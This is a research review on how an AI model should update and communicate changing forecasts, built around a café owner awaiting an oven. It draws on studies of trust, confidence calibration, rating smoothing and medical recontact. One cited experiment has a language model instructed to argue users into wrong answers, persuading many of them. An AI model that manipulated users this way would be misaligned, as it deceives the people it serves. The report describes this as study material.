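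Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that students may have expected the trend to continue and been pleased when it did. When the forecast rose from Monday to Tuesday, the snowfall was higher still in 72% of cases. The forecasters were too slow to raise their figures, so anyone who expected even more snow would usually have been right. But all the forecasts came from a single storm in February 2017, so the same error could have affected many of them. In the 2020 study's first experiment, trust was about the same whether the outcome continued the trend or contradicted it, which is some evidence against the idea that students were pleased to see the trend continue.

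Their other explanation is that people take a change as a sign that the forecast is uncertain. In 2023, the range of snowfall that wouldn't surprise students grew by 0.62 inches for each extra inch of change. People who expect a wide range are less disappointed by a miss, which fits the finding that changes raised trust most when Tuesday's forecast turned out to be more than three inches off. This explanation is the better supported of the two, though the experiment wasn't designed to separate them.

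The studies also found different effects of showing probabilities, and the reason for this difference is clearer. Half the students in the first 2020 experiment also saw a probability, which made no significant difference. Those probabilities ranged from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow fell half the time regardless of the probability shown. In 2023, the researchers adjusted the probabilities to roughly match the outcomes. An assistant therefore can't expect to gain trust by adding percentages unless they are reasonably well calibrated.

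### Wider ranges and early warnings

Some forecasts change in width as well as in level. If the owner hears that the oven will come between 6 and 12 April, and later that it will come between 3 and 15 April, the assistant has become less certain. In *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle showed people pairs of such ranges from a fictional climate scientist. People trusted the scientist more when the second range was narrower than the first, and less when it was wider.

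In their second experiment, the researchers moved only one end of the range at a time. Lowering the bottom end reduced trust and raising the top end did not, but the difference between these effects fell just short of statistical significance. People may have read a higher top end as a warning of greater danger and a lower bottom end as a sign that the scientist knew less. Narrower ranges did not increase trust overall in this experiment.

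Penalising a good forecaster for widening a range is unfair, because some news, such as the supplier's message about high demand, makes the outcome less certain. An assistant that kept its range narrow after such a message would look more competent, but it would be less honest about how uncertain the outcome had become.

A forecaster who admits uncertainty at the start seems to lose less trust later. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictional statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. The finding later changed. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that people lost less trust if the authority had said from the beginning that its finding was uncertain. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result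 from Batteux and colleagues, who found that trust in a government representative fell less after bad news about a vaccine if the first message had been open about the uncertainty.

Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little harm in the meantime. Stedtnitz and colleagues found only small negative effects when they surveyed 2,165 people about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust. The rise in trust from adding a probability to the snow forecasts is therefore not typical. It may be because the students rated how far they trusted the forecasts for a decision, and they needed the probability to decide, whereas the pooled studies measured trust in the source.

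By these results, the owner's assistant did itself a favour on 1 March when it said 85% and not "it will arrive".

### How far this carries over to weeks of advice

The student samples are probably the smallest problem. The trend effect also appeared among American adults recruited online, and Burgeno and Joslyn cite evidence that non-students use probabilities about as well as students do. A bigger concern is that the main snow results come from four experiments, three from 2020 and one from 2023, that share one task and are all part of a single dissertation, Burgeno's *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*.

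The speed of the feedback matters more. Students learned the outcome right after each decision, up to 130 times in one session, so they could see how good the forecasts were and that Tuesday's were slightly better than Monday's. The owner gets one outcome, two weeks after her deadline, so on 1 April she has seen the assistant change its forecast but can't yet tell whether it was right.

The ratings students gave before they knew the outcome are a better guide to her reaction. In the 2020 experiments, a change lowered those ratings too, but less than it lowered the later ones. In 2023 it raised them slightly (odds ratio 0.95 per inch). The probability helped more before the outcome was known (odds ratio 0.65) than afterwards (0.80). A change on its own is therefore unlikely to reduce her trust in the assistant much before the oven is due, and a calibrated probability may help most during the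 weeks when she has nothing else to judge the assistant by.

Snow forecasts are also unusually familiar, because people have seen weather forecasts change all their lives, and many know that the latest one is usually the best. Few have followed an AI assistant's forecast of a delivery for a month. The owner might think the assistant is correcting a mistake when its forecast changes, particularly if it doesn't say what caused the change. The experiments can't show whether she would, because they took place in one sitting. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* calls for studies of longer-term reactions.

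The most important difference may be that the weather service never told the students what to do. It forecast the inches of snow, and they decided whether to close. An assistant that says "don't reserve the backup" in March and "reserve it" in April has reversed its advice as well as its forecast. Burgeno and Joslyn warn that people may tolerate this less well. They cite a study of Hurricane Katrina in which conflicting evacuation orders made some residents of New Orleans take the storm less seriously and stay. Those orders conflicted in the middle of an emergency, so they are a poor comparison for advice about an oven. But the snow experiments don't estimate the effect of reversing advice, and the assistant will have to reverse its advice if the oven's figure falls below 75%.

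## How users respond when an AI's confidence changes or proves wrong

The owner may judge her assistant differently from a weather service when its figures change or turn out wrong. Researchers have tested how people respond to AI advisers in three main ways:

- The AI's confidence varies from one question to the next.
- The AI's confidence proves wrong.
- The AI gives a false answer, and somebody later corrects it.

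There appears to be no experiment in which an AI assistant revises its confidence about one open decision over days or weeks. The owner will see this kind of revision in March.

Some experiments measure how much people say they trust the AI. Others measure reliance, which is whether and how far people act on its advice. Only reliance determines whether the owner pays €2,000 for a backup oven, and in several experiments trust and reliance did not change together.

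### The nearest tests of a changing forecast

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to the timescale considered here. The researchers ran an eight-month forecasting tournament with questions such as what the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar would be on 29 June 2018. Everybody saw charts of past data, and one group also saw a machine's forecast, which changed as new data came in. Comparing the groups, the researchers estimated that people gave the machine's forecast 14% of the weight and their own view 86%. With those weights, somebody who put the chance of having an oven on time at 60% and then saw a machine's forecast of 85% would move only to 63.5%.

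These forecasters had views of their own, and the machine was a statistical model that couldn't provide reasons for its forecasts. The café owner asked because she had no forecast, so she will probably give her assistant far more weight than they gave the machine. That can mislead her if the assistant is slow to update. On the exchange-rate question, people who could see the machine's forecast began with similar forecasts to those who couldn't. Later, the people without it moved towards the right answer, while those who could see it stayed closer to the machine's forecast.

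*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested how pilots respond when a computer aid's confidence changes during a task. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its confidence continually updated. Pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is encouraging for an assistant that may have to reverse its advice, but the pilots were experts who followed the updates for minutes rather than weeks.

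People can also overlook a large change on the screen. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants inspecting roads for potholes with a drone could leave the job to its automatic system. When the weather turned bad, a reliability indicator showed a large drop. Participants who got no other prompt kept using the automatic system, although they would have done better by hand. A verbal prompt at that moment clearly improved detection, and three other kinds of prompt seemed to help too. If an assistant only replaces 85% with 60% in an old chat, the user may carry on as before.

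### Five confident mistakes

The best evidence on how users respond when an AI's confidence proves wrong comes from a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). Each participant saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned whether the answer was right.

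A control group saw only normal answers, about 70% of which were right, with higher confidence on the right answers than on the wrong ones. Two other groups saw ten normal answers, then five with misleading confidence, then 45 more normal ones. In one group, those five answers were wrong but had 70% to 100% confidence, and in the other they were right but had only 10% to 40% confidence.

The five confident mistakes had a lasting effect. Participants who saw them bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. The bets measure reliance on the confidence figure more than belief in the answers, because participants could bet that the AI was wrong.

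Answers that were right but underconfident lowered bets much less than confident mistakes did, but they cost participants almost as much money. After the misleading answers, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 for people who had seen underconfident answers and 4.0 for those who had seen confident mistakes. An assistant that always understated its confidence might therefore keep more of its users' trust, but it wouldn't serve them much better.

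Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes. The table shows some of the results, with winnings counted from the 19th question onwards.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
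| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

A single mistake had a small effect that could be due to chance. After five mistakes, people eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group did, but they still bet less.

The game probably exaggerates how strongly people would react to one failed forecast. Apart from the planted mistakes, every answer with a confidence above 55% was right, so users had never seen such an answer fail before the first planted mistake. Outside the game, forecasts made with a calibrated 85% confidence are wrong about 15% of the time. The game also took under seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken such reactions.

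### What an old, high figure can cost

Suppose the supplier announces a delay on 12 March that should cut the chance of the oven arriving on time from 85% to 40%. If the assistant doesn't update its estimate and the oven is late, the owner will see a confident mistake, even though 85% was reasonable on 1 March. Revising the estimate to 40% would make a late delivery consistent with what the assistant told her, and would give her time to reserve a backup.

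One failure of this kind may do little harm, but old figures tend to fail together. If an assistant's 85% forecasts were calibrated and independent, five in a row would fail only about once in 13,000 times. Such a run is much more likely if the assistant checks nothing for a month, because its figures for the oven, the electrician and the grinder all leave out that month's news. The owner would then be right to doubt its confidence, but in the betting game people remained doubtful after the problem had ended.

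The effect also spread to other subjects. In another version of the game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident mistakes in only one of them. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. An outdated figure for the grinder's stock could therefore make the owner discount a sound warning about the oven.

### When people can tell that confidence is wrong

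Participants in the betting game learned the truth after every question. Without that feedback, most people don't notice that an AI's confidence is too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify the cities in photographs. Each person chose a city, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed between groups.

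| AI's average confidence | Noticed that it was too low or too high | Adopted the AI's advice | Accuracy gained with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, too low | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, calibrated | | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, too high | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Adoption of the AI's advice differed by about 30 points between the lowest and highest confidence, but the groups' ratings of trust in the AI did not differ significantly, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect. People followed the confidence figures without realising they were wrong, rejecting good advice when confidence was too low and accepting bad advice when it was too high.

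In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after each practice task and a summary of the AI's performance. About three-quarters of participants now recognised a miscalibrated AI, and those with an overconfident one accepted bad advice less often. But they also rejected good advice more often, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

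People who were helped to see that the AI was underconfident trusted its answers less, on average, than people in the first experiment who had received no such help (4.4 compared with 5.0). This reaction is the odder of the two, because learning that the AI was right more often than its confidence suggested should have made people trust its answers more. Participants seem to have treated a fault in the confidence figure as a fault in the AI as a whole. Because they received the label, the feedback and the summary together, the experiment can't show which of these lowered their trust.

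A general warning such as "my estimates tend to run high" would probably help the café owner much less than a better estimate. She would have to work out for herself how far to lower the 85%, and she might ignore the assistant altogether. If the developer knows that the assistant's 85% forecasts come true only 74% of the time, the assistant should say 74%.

Showing more numbers doesn't reliably help people catch mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), some participants saw the AI's probability for every possible answer. When the AI's top answer was wrong, they found the right one in 37.5% of cases on visual puzzles and 35% on logic questions. Written explanations from a language model raised this to 47.5% on the logic questions but seemed to lower it to 16.2% on the puzzles, although that drop could be due to chance.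 The probabilities for a given question never changed, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed a revision.

### When a chatbot corrects itself

An owner waiting for an oven could learn that it will be late from her assistant or from someone else, such as the courier. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared corrections from different sources. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly social chatbot, for about 15 minutes. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one of three sources corrected it: Drew itself, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

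All three corrections worked about equally well. Belief in the false statement fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Ratings of Drew differed more:

| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The advantage of self-correction was about 0.8 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The test statistics imply that Sen and Lee analysed about 102 of the 120 participants, so the true size of the effect is fairly uncertain.

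Participants gave several reasons for trusting the chatbot, Drew, after it corrected itself. Some saw the correction as a sign of honesty or as evidence that Drew learned from its errors, and others came to see the error as a good-faith mistake. One said that a little misinformation made the bot "feel more real". In the other groups, Drew's friendliness could make participants suspicious. One participant who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry concluded that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a lie.

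Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging the credibility of the chatbot, Drew. Their design supports only the narrower claim that participants trusted Drew more when it corrected itself than when somebody else corrected it. They asked about trust only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so trust may have fallen in all three groups. They also measured only stated trust, not whether participants would act on Drew's next piece of advice.

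One risk is that a correction can make an assistant seem more reliable than it is. In this study, the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction, so participants who thought that Drew had learned something were wrong. A prompt revision of the oven forecast gives the owner good evidence that the assistant checks its sources, but little evidence of how accurate its next forecast will be.

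Unlike the 85% forecast, Drew's claim about spinach was false from the start. People might forgive an outdated forecast more easily than a mistake, but Sen and Lee's experiment didn't test that. Their results still give the assistant a reason to tell the owner about a delay before she finds it on the courier's page.

### How one answer affects the next decision

The owner's response to a revised figure may depend partly on the assistant's previous answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems, which were science questions for people without special training and diagnoses for doctors. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided whether to switch. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

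That rating predicted what people did on the next problem. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. This correlation is based on averages for each level of trust, pooled across people, so it partly reflects differences between trusting and sceptical people and overstates how well one rating predicts one decision.

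Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to offset these tendencies. When users' trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which raised accuracy on those problems by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Giving either kind of explanation every time generally helped less. A forced ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did little when trust was low.

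An ordinary assistant doesn't get a trust rating after each answer, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably infer one from the interaction. It could still use the stakes as a guide. If it was right about several small things in March, the owner may be most ready to accept its oven forecast when she most needs to question it. Before 1 April, the assistant should remind her what could make the figure wrong.

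### How far people update their view of an AI

People often don't change their stated view of an AI after seeing it succeed or fail. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI was right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate didn't change.

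Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in people's estimates with those that Bayes' rule would justify and found a slope of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among estimates that did change, the slope was 0.95. The overall slope therefore combines many estimates that didn't change with a smaller number that changed by about the right amount. The 0.95 slope doesn't prove that people update well whenever they update, because it leaves out everyone who should have changed their estimate and didn't.

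Some of the unchanged estimates may be harmless. Suppose the owner believes her assistant is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get 7 of 10 questions right. One more right answer should raise her estimate only to 8 out of 11, or 73%. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she will report 70% both times. But rounding doesn't justify keeping the same estimate through all 30 decisions. Participants who did so ended up an average of 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else, although both groups had started at about 30.

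People were more likely to change their estimate when the result surprised them. So an owner who expects her assistant to be right will probably notice a clear failure, but a run of ordinary successes may barely affect her stated opinion of it. Her reliance on it could change even if that opinion doesn't, and the reanalysis did not model reliance and stated opinion together.

### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

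*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much users' responses depend on learning whether the advice was right. In the first three experiments, students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then got AI advice on five of them. Most participants got this advice by conversing with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four of these questions, some students got only correct advice and others got only incorrect advice. On the fifth, the advice always contradicted the student's answer.

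The table shows how often the model persuaded the student on that fifth question. In the first two experiments, the student had little confidence about it. In the third, the student was right and very confident, so the model always argued for a wrong answer.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
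| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on a model that had misled them. Without feedback, the model's record made no clear difference, because the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Even with feedback, after giving four wrong answers in a row, the model still persuaded 61% of the students who were unsure.

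Users' stated opinions of a model were again a poor guide to whether they followed its advice. In the experiment where unsure students got no feedback, those given the consistently wrong model rated it as wrong more often than those given the consistently right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed its advice just as often.

Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the model mostly started high and fell only when people saw mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the model gave good answers. The owner will see no outcome before her deadline, so she may rely heavily on the assistant throughout March without any evidence that she should.

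The assistant could give her evidence sooner by making forecasts she can check before 1 April. On 1 March it could tell her there is a 60% chance of a shipping notice by 1 April, and it could make similar forecasts for the electrician's reply or the grinder's return to stock. A few results can't establish whether an assistant is calibrated, but four were enough to change how Jones and colleagues' students behaved.

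The model was trying to persuade the students, which an ordinary assistant shouldn't do. In the third experiment, it persuaded 42% of students when it could argue its case in conversation and 17% when it just stated an answer. If this holds for revisions, the owner may give less attention to "now 60%" alone than to the same figure with a reason.

### Over days and months

In a fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, Jones and colleagues compared language models with human advisers. People accepted the model's answer in 83% of cases and the human's in 65%. Acceptance also depended more on past accuracy for the model. On the last question, people accepted its answer 90% of the time if all its earlier answers had been right and 55% if only half had been. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

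*A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, a longer study with similar results, compared how people took advice from humans and algorithms over several days. People used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human. This difference was large at first and then tended to shrink, which suggests that early mistakes matter most. If the assistant's first checkable forecast in March is badly wrong, the owner may be slow to act on a good warning later that month.

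Evidence from ordinary work over longer periods is scarce. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure trust and reliance right after people use an AI. One exception it describes is a field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time although they recognised its imperfections. Those professionals could compare its advice with one case after another, but the owner has only one oven on order, so she will have to judge a changing forecast largely by the reasons the assistant gives her.

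## When to tell the user, what to write and what to keep

An assistant that checks on the oven every morning in March could write to the owner about 30 times, but most of those messages would be of no use to her. Whether one is worth sending depends more on whether the new figure changes what she should do by 1 April than on how far the figure has moved.

### What a message is worth

If the chance of a late oven rises from 15% to 19%, it is still below the 25% at which the owner would reserve the backup, so telling her saves her nothing. A rise to 35% crosses that threshold. If she weren't told, she would go without a backup at an expected cost of about €2,770 instead of paying €2,000, so the message is worth about €770 to her.

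| Chance of a late oven | Better choice on 1 April | Saved by telling her |
|---|---|---|
| 19%, after one weak hint | Don't reserve | €0 |
| 28%, after three weak hints | Reserve | About €235 |
| 35%, after the message about high demand | Reserve | About €770 |

But interrupting her has a cost. If reading and thinking about a message takes €20 worth of her time, a single message is worth sending once the chance of a late oven is a quarter of a percentage point above the threshold. Thirty daily messages would cost her €600, though, and she might stop reading them before the important one came.

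The message is equally useful on any day that leaves the café owner time to act, and useless on 2 April. ODNI asks US intelligence analysts to keep track of their customers' schedules so that analysis arrives while the customer can still use it. The US National Hurricane Center builds the lead time into its alerts. *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2011) explains that the center issues a watch 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds and a warning 36 hours before. A watch means that hurricane or tropical storm conditions are possible, and a warning means that the center expects them. Messages to the café owner could use the same two levels, with an early note that she may need the backup and a later one that it is time to decide.

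### Whether to act now or wait

On 12 March, the chance of a late oven is 35%, and the owner would reserve if she had to decide that day. She can wait, because the price stays the same until 1 April and the shipping notice may still come.

Suppose that, among customers who got the message about high demand, 90% of those with late ovens and 60% of the others have received no notice by 28 March. She then has a 30% chance of getting the notice, which would cut the chance of a late oven to 12%, and a 70% chance of not getting it, which would raise the chance of a late oven to 44%. She would pay for the backup only if she got no notice. Her expected cost is about €1,685 if she waits, compared with €2,000 if she reserves on 12 March.

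If she waits, the dealer might sell the backup before she decides, and she would then face the full expected loss of €2,770. At these figures, she should still wait unless the chance of that sale is more than about 29%.

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) applies this reasoning to medical tests. A doctor who learns about a patient in stages can act at any stage or order another test. The test is worth ordering only if it is expected to reduce the harm from wrong decisions by enough to justify its price, delay and discomfort. The paper's rule for when to treat weighs the harm of a false alarm (treating a healthy patient) against the harm of a miss (not treating a sick one). With the owner's costs, the rule gives the same 25% threshold.

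Foo and Chang tried the method on four sets of past patient records. For three of these sets, the table gives the average penalty per patient for acting at each stage, including the penalty for the tests. A false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 5.

| Condition | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.116 |
| Heart disease | 0.486 | 0.444 | 0.476 |
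| Diabetes | 0.446 | 0.447 | 0.478 |

For breast cancer, waiting for the full laboratory review was worthwhile. For heart disease, acting after the exercise test had the lowest total cost. The model predicted best after the final stage, which included imaging, but that stage reduced the cost of wrong decisions by only 0.008 and added 0.04 in test costs. In the diabetes records, moving from the first stage to the second left about 95% of the recommendations unchanged, so there was little to gain. In the fourth set, from intensive care, the last stage changed the recommendation for about 11% of patients and made decisions much better.

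Foo and Chang chose the test costs for illustration, and different costs could change which stage is best, particularly for diabetes, where the first two are almost level. They also picked one stage for all patients, although the theory requires a separate decision for each. An assistant with one user can make a decision for her alone if it knows her costs and deadline.

### When she has already paid

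Suppose the owner reserves the backup early, and the dealer will refund €1,500 if she cancels by 1 April. Cancelling makes sense only if the expected loss from having no backup is below €1,500, which means the chance of a late oven must be below about 19%, compared with a threshold of 25% before she paid.

Between 19% and 25%, she should therefore keep her reservation if she has one and not make one if she doesn't. An assistant that ignored this would tell her to reserve at 26% and then to cancel at 24%, which would lose her €500. If she could get no refund, no news about the oven could justify cancelling.

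This is a good reason to change advice less often than the estimate behind it. Some forecasters go further and hold back the estimate itself.

### The case for smoothing

Credit-rating agencies rate borrowers by how likely they are to default. *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Cantor and Mann, 2006), published by the agency Moody's, explains why Moody's keeps its ratings steady. Investors act on the ratings, and those actions are expensive to undo. For example, some fund managers have to sell a bond when its rating falls below a set level. If the rating soon recovered, they would have to pay once to sell the bond and again to buy it back.

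Cantor and Mann compared Moody's ratings with ratings derived from share prices for 2,820 borrowers between 1999 and 2005. The price-based ratings changed 18 times for every change by Moody's. They were somewhat better at ranking borrowers by their risk of default within a year, with an accuracy score of 84.6% against slightly more than 80% for Moody's. But only 13.7% of them stayed the same for a full year, compared with about 78% of Moody's.

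The two analysts then steadied the price-based ratings by changing them only when the gap between the published rating and the latest one was large enough. To match Moody's stability, the gap had to reach five steps on a 21-step scale, and at that threshold Moody's ratings were slightly more accurate. Waiting to see whether a gap lasted worked less well than looking at its size alone. On this evidence, an assistant meant to send fewer messages should skip small changes and report large ones without waiting a week to see if they last.

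Weather forecasters give a different reason, their credibility. Berg and Brown's slides describe the previous official forecast as a strong constraint on the next one, and advise against sudden moves "unless you really, really have to". Their example is Hurricane Dennis in July 2005. The computer models first pointed to the western end of the Florida panhandle, then swung sharply towards New Orleans. The forecasters moved their track only as far as Alabama. Within 12 hours the models had swung back east, which left the official forecast near the middle of them and very close to the path Dennis took.

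The policy is still in force. *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues, 2024) states that official forecasts must keep continuity to maintain public confidence, and that these forecasts are at least as accurate as the best models.

### The case against it

Holding a figure steady to avoid reversals delays information. Löffler (2002), in *Avoiding the rating bounce*, modelled a credit rating agency that changes a rating only when it is unlikely to have to reverse the change soon. The model reproduced patterns in real ratings: changes are rare, they lag behind the borrower's true risk, and one change tends to predict another. Löffler estimated that avoiding reversals can lose more information than checking on a borrower only twice a year. An assistant that checks daily but holds its figure steady therefore risks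 wasting those checks.

Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics*, found the same fault in the size of rating changes. Agencies make only about 70% of the justified change when they downgrade and 60% when they upgrade. The rest follows later, so an outsider can predict it.

For the café owner, moving the estimate only partway can reverse the advice. Halfway from 15% to 35% is 25%, or 24.8% without rounding, which is just below the threshold at which she would arrange a backup. She would go without one and lose the €770 that a timely message could have saved her.

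The hurricane example doesn't really support smoothing either. Each model run contains some random error, so a forecaster who has just seen one large swing should move only part of the way toward it. A likelihood ratio already accounts for this, since a noisy source gets a ratio close to 1. Smoothing means changing the forecast by less than the forecaster's own belief has changed. Dennis is also a single case, and the forecasters chose it after they knew where the storm went.

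The snow studies by Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that forecasters lose more trust by being wrong than by changing the forecast. Fear of losing the owner's trust is therefore a weak reason to withhold a change that the evidence supports.

Cantor and Mann's point about actions that are costly to reverse still holds, and Moody's shows how to respect it without hiding news. While keeping a rating steady, it can publish an outlook or put the borrower on a watchlist. Borrowers on review for a downgrade went on to default about as often as borrowers rated two steps lower with a stable outlook. Outlooks and watchlists therefore carried information that the headline rating lacked, and users who read them alongside the rating got a more accurate but modestly less stable measure.

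### Rules for sending

The assistant should update its estimate in full whenever the evidence justifies it, and decide separately whether to write. Four events are good reasons for a message:

- The best action is no longer the one it last recommended, or will change unless good news comes.
- The agreed check date has arrived.
- It has found an error in something it told the owner.
- It can no longer check, for instance because it has lost access to her mail.

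For the first rule, the assistant has to compare today's position with what the owner last heard, not with yesterday's figure. *ATS 7*, on the blog pangearesearch, describes an imaginary analyst who rates a risk as moderate in January. A run of small developments follows, none of which seems big enough to justify a revision, so the rating is still moderate in June although the overall picture has changed a lot. The three weak hints about the oven could go unreported in the same way, because the assistant would never send anything if it waited for a ten-point jump.

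When the estimate is near the threshold where the advice would change, the assistant should say that the choice is close. At 26%, reserving saves the owner an expected €80, and the estimate could easily be off by more than a percentage point. Telling her "It's nearly a toss-up, and reserving is the safer option" is more useful than giving a firm instruction and withdrawing it two days later.

The second rule differs from intelligence practice. ODNI says that a daily report need not mention a judgment that hasn't changed. Readers of a daily report can see that it came out as usual, but if the café owner hears nothing on 28 March, she can't tell whether the oven is on track or the scheduled task has stopped. A one-line message that the assistant checked and the advice stands is worth the interruption that close to the deadline.

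### What happens when medical laboratories revise their results

Genetic testing has dealt with revised advice for years. A laboratory that finds an unusual variant in a patient's gene classifies it as harmful, harmless or of uncertain significance. Doctors use that classification to advise on screening or surgery, but the laboratory may change it later as evidence builds up. This happens over years rather than weeks, but the patient, like the café owner, may be acting on an answer that its source no longer supports.

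Laboratories revise their classifications of genetic variants fairly often. *Characterization of variant reclassification and patient re-contact in a cancer genetics clinic* (2022) found that laboratories had reclassified 8.4% of 2,503 variants over 24 years, typically after 1.7 years. *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting* (Hahn, 2024) reports a rate of 7.2% for cancer clinics in Ontario, and most of those changes were downgrades. ADLM's *The Case for Reanalyzing Variant Calls* reports that one large American laboratory issued nearly 60,000 amended reports after 1.67 million initial tests.

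Few of these revisions change what the patient should do. At the cancer genetics clinic, 21 of 232 did. The clinic tried to tell the patient about the change in 97% of all reclassifications, usually by letter, with a median delay of 13 days and a longest delay of 589. Staff always tried when the change affected the patient's care, and in 20 of those 21 cases they both phoned and wrote. Matching the effort to the stakes in this way is sensible, and an assistant could do the same by sending a notification when a revision changes what the user should do and leaving a note in the chat otherwise.

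Elsewhere, recontact depends on who takes responsibility for it. *Recontact in clinical practice*, a survey of 20 genetics services in the United Kingdom, found that 19 had recontacted patients about important new information, but only three did so routinely and seven had a procedure. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* describes some laboratories that regularly review all their variants and others that wait for a doctor to send new information. In *Unrecognised actionability for breast cancer risk variants*, an Australian study, only four of nine clinic representatives said that laboratories routinely told them when an uncertain variant turned out to be harmful. Under European guidelines quoted in *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services*, laboratories aren't expected to recheck old data systematically, but a laboratory that changes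 a classification is responsible for issuing a new report and alerting the doctors concerned.

*Imprecision medicine* (2025) found that at least 1.6% of the variant classifications in the medical records of 5,158 patients at two American centres were out of date. In 26 cases the laboratory had updated a public database but nobody had told the patient. Under American guidance, the doctor, the laboratory and the patient share responsibility for telling patients. Andrew Stergachis, who led the work, told the Brotman Baty Institute's *Imprecision Medicine* that sharing the responsibility leaves no one responsible.

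The same gap can occur between the café owner and her assistant. The 1 March message ended with "I suggest checking again on 28 March". The owner may take that as a promise that the assistant will check, even though no task is scheduled. Whenever the assistant proposes a next check, it has to state who will do it.

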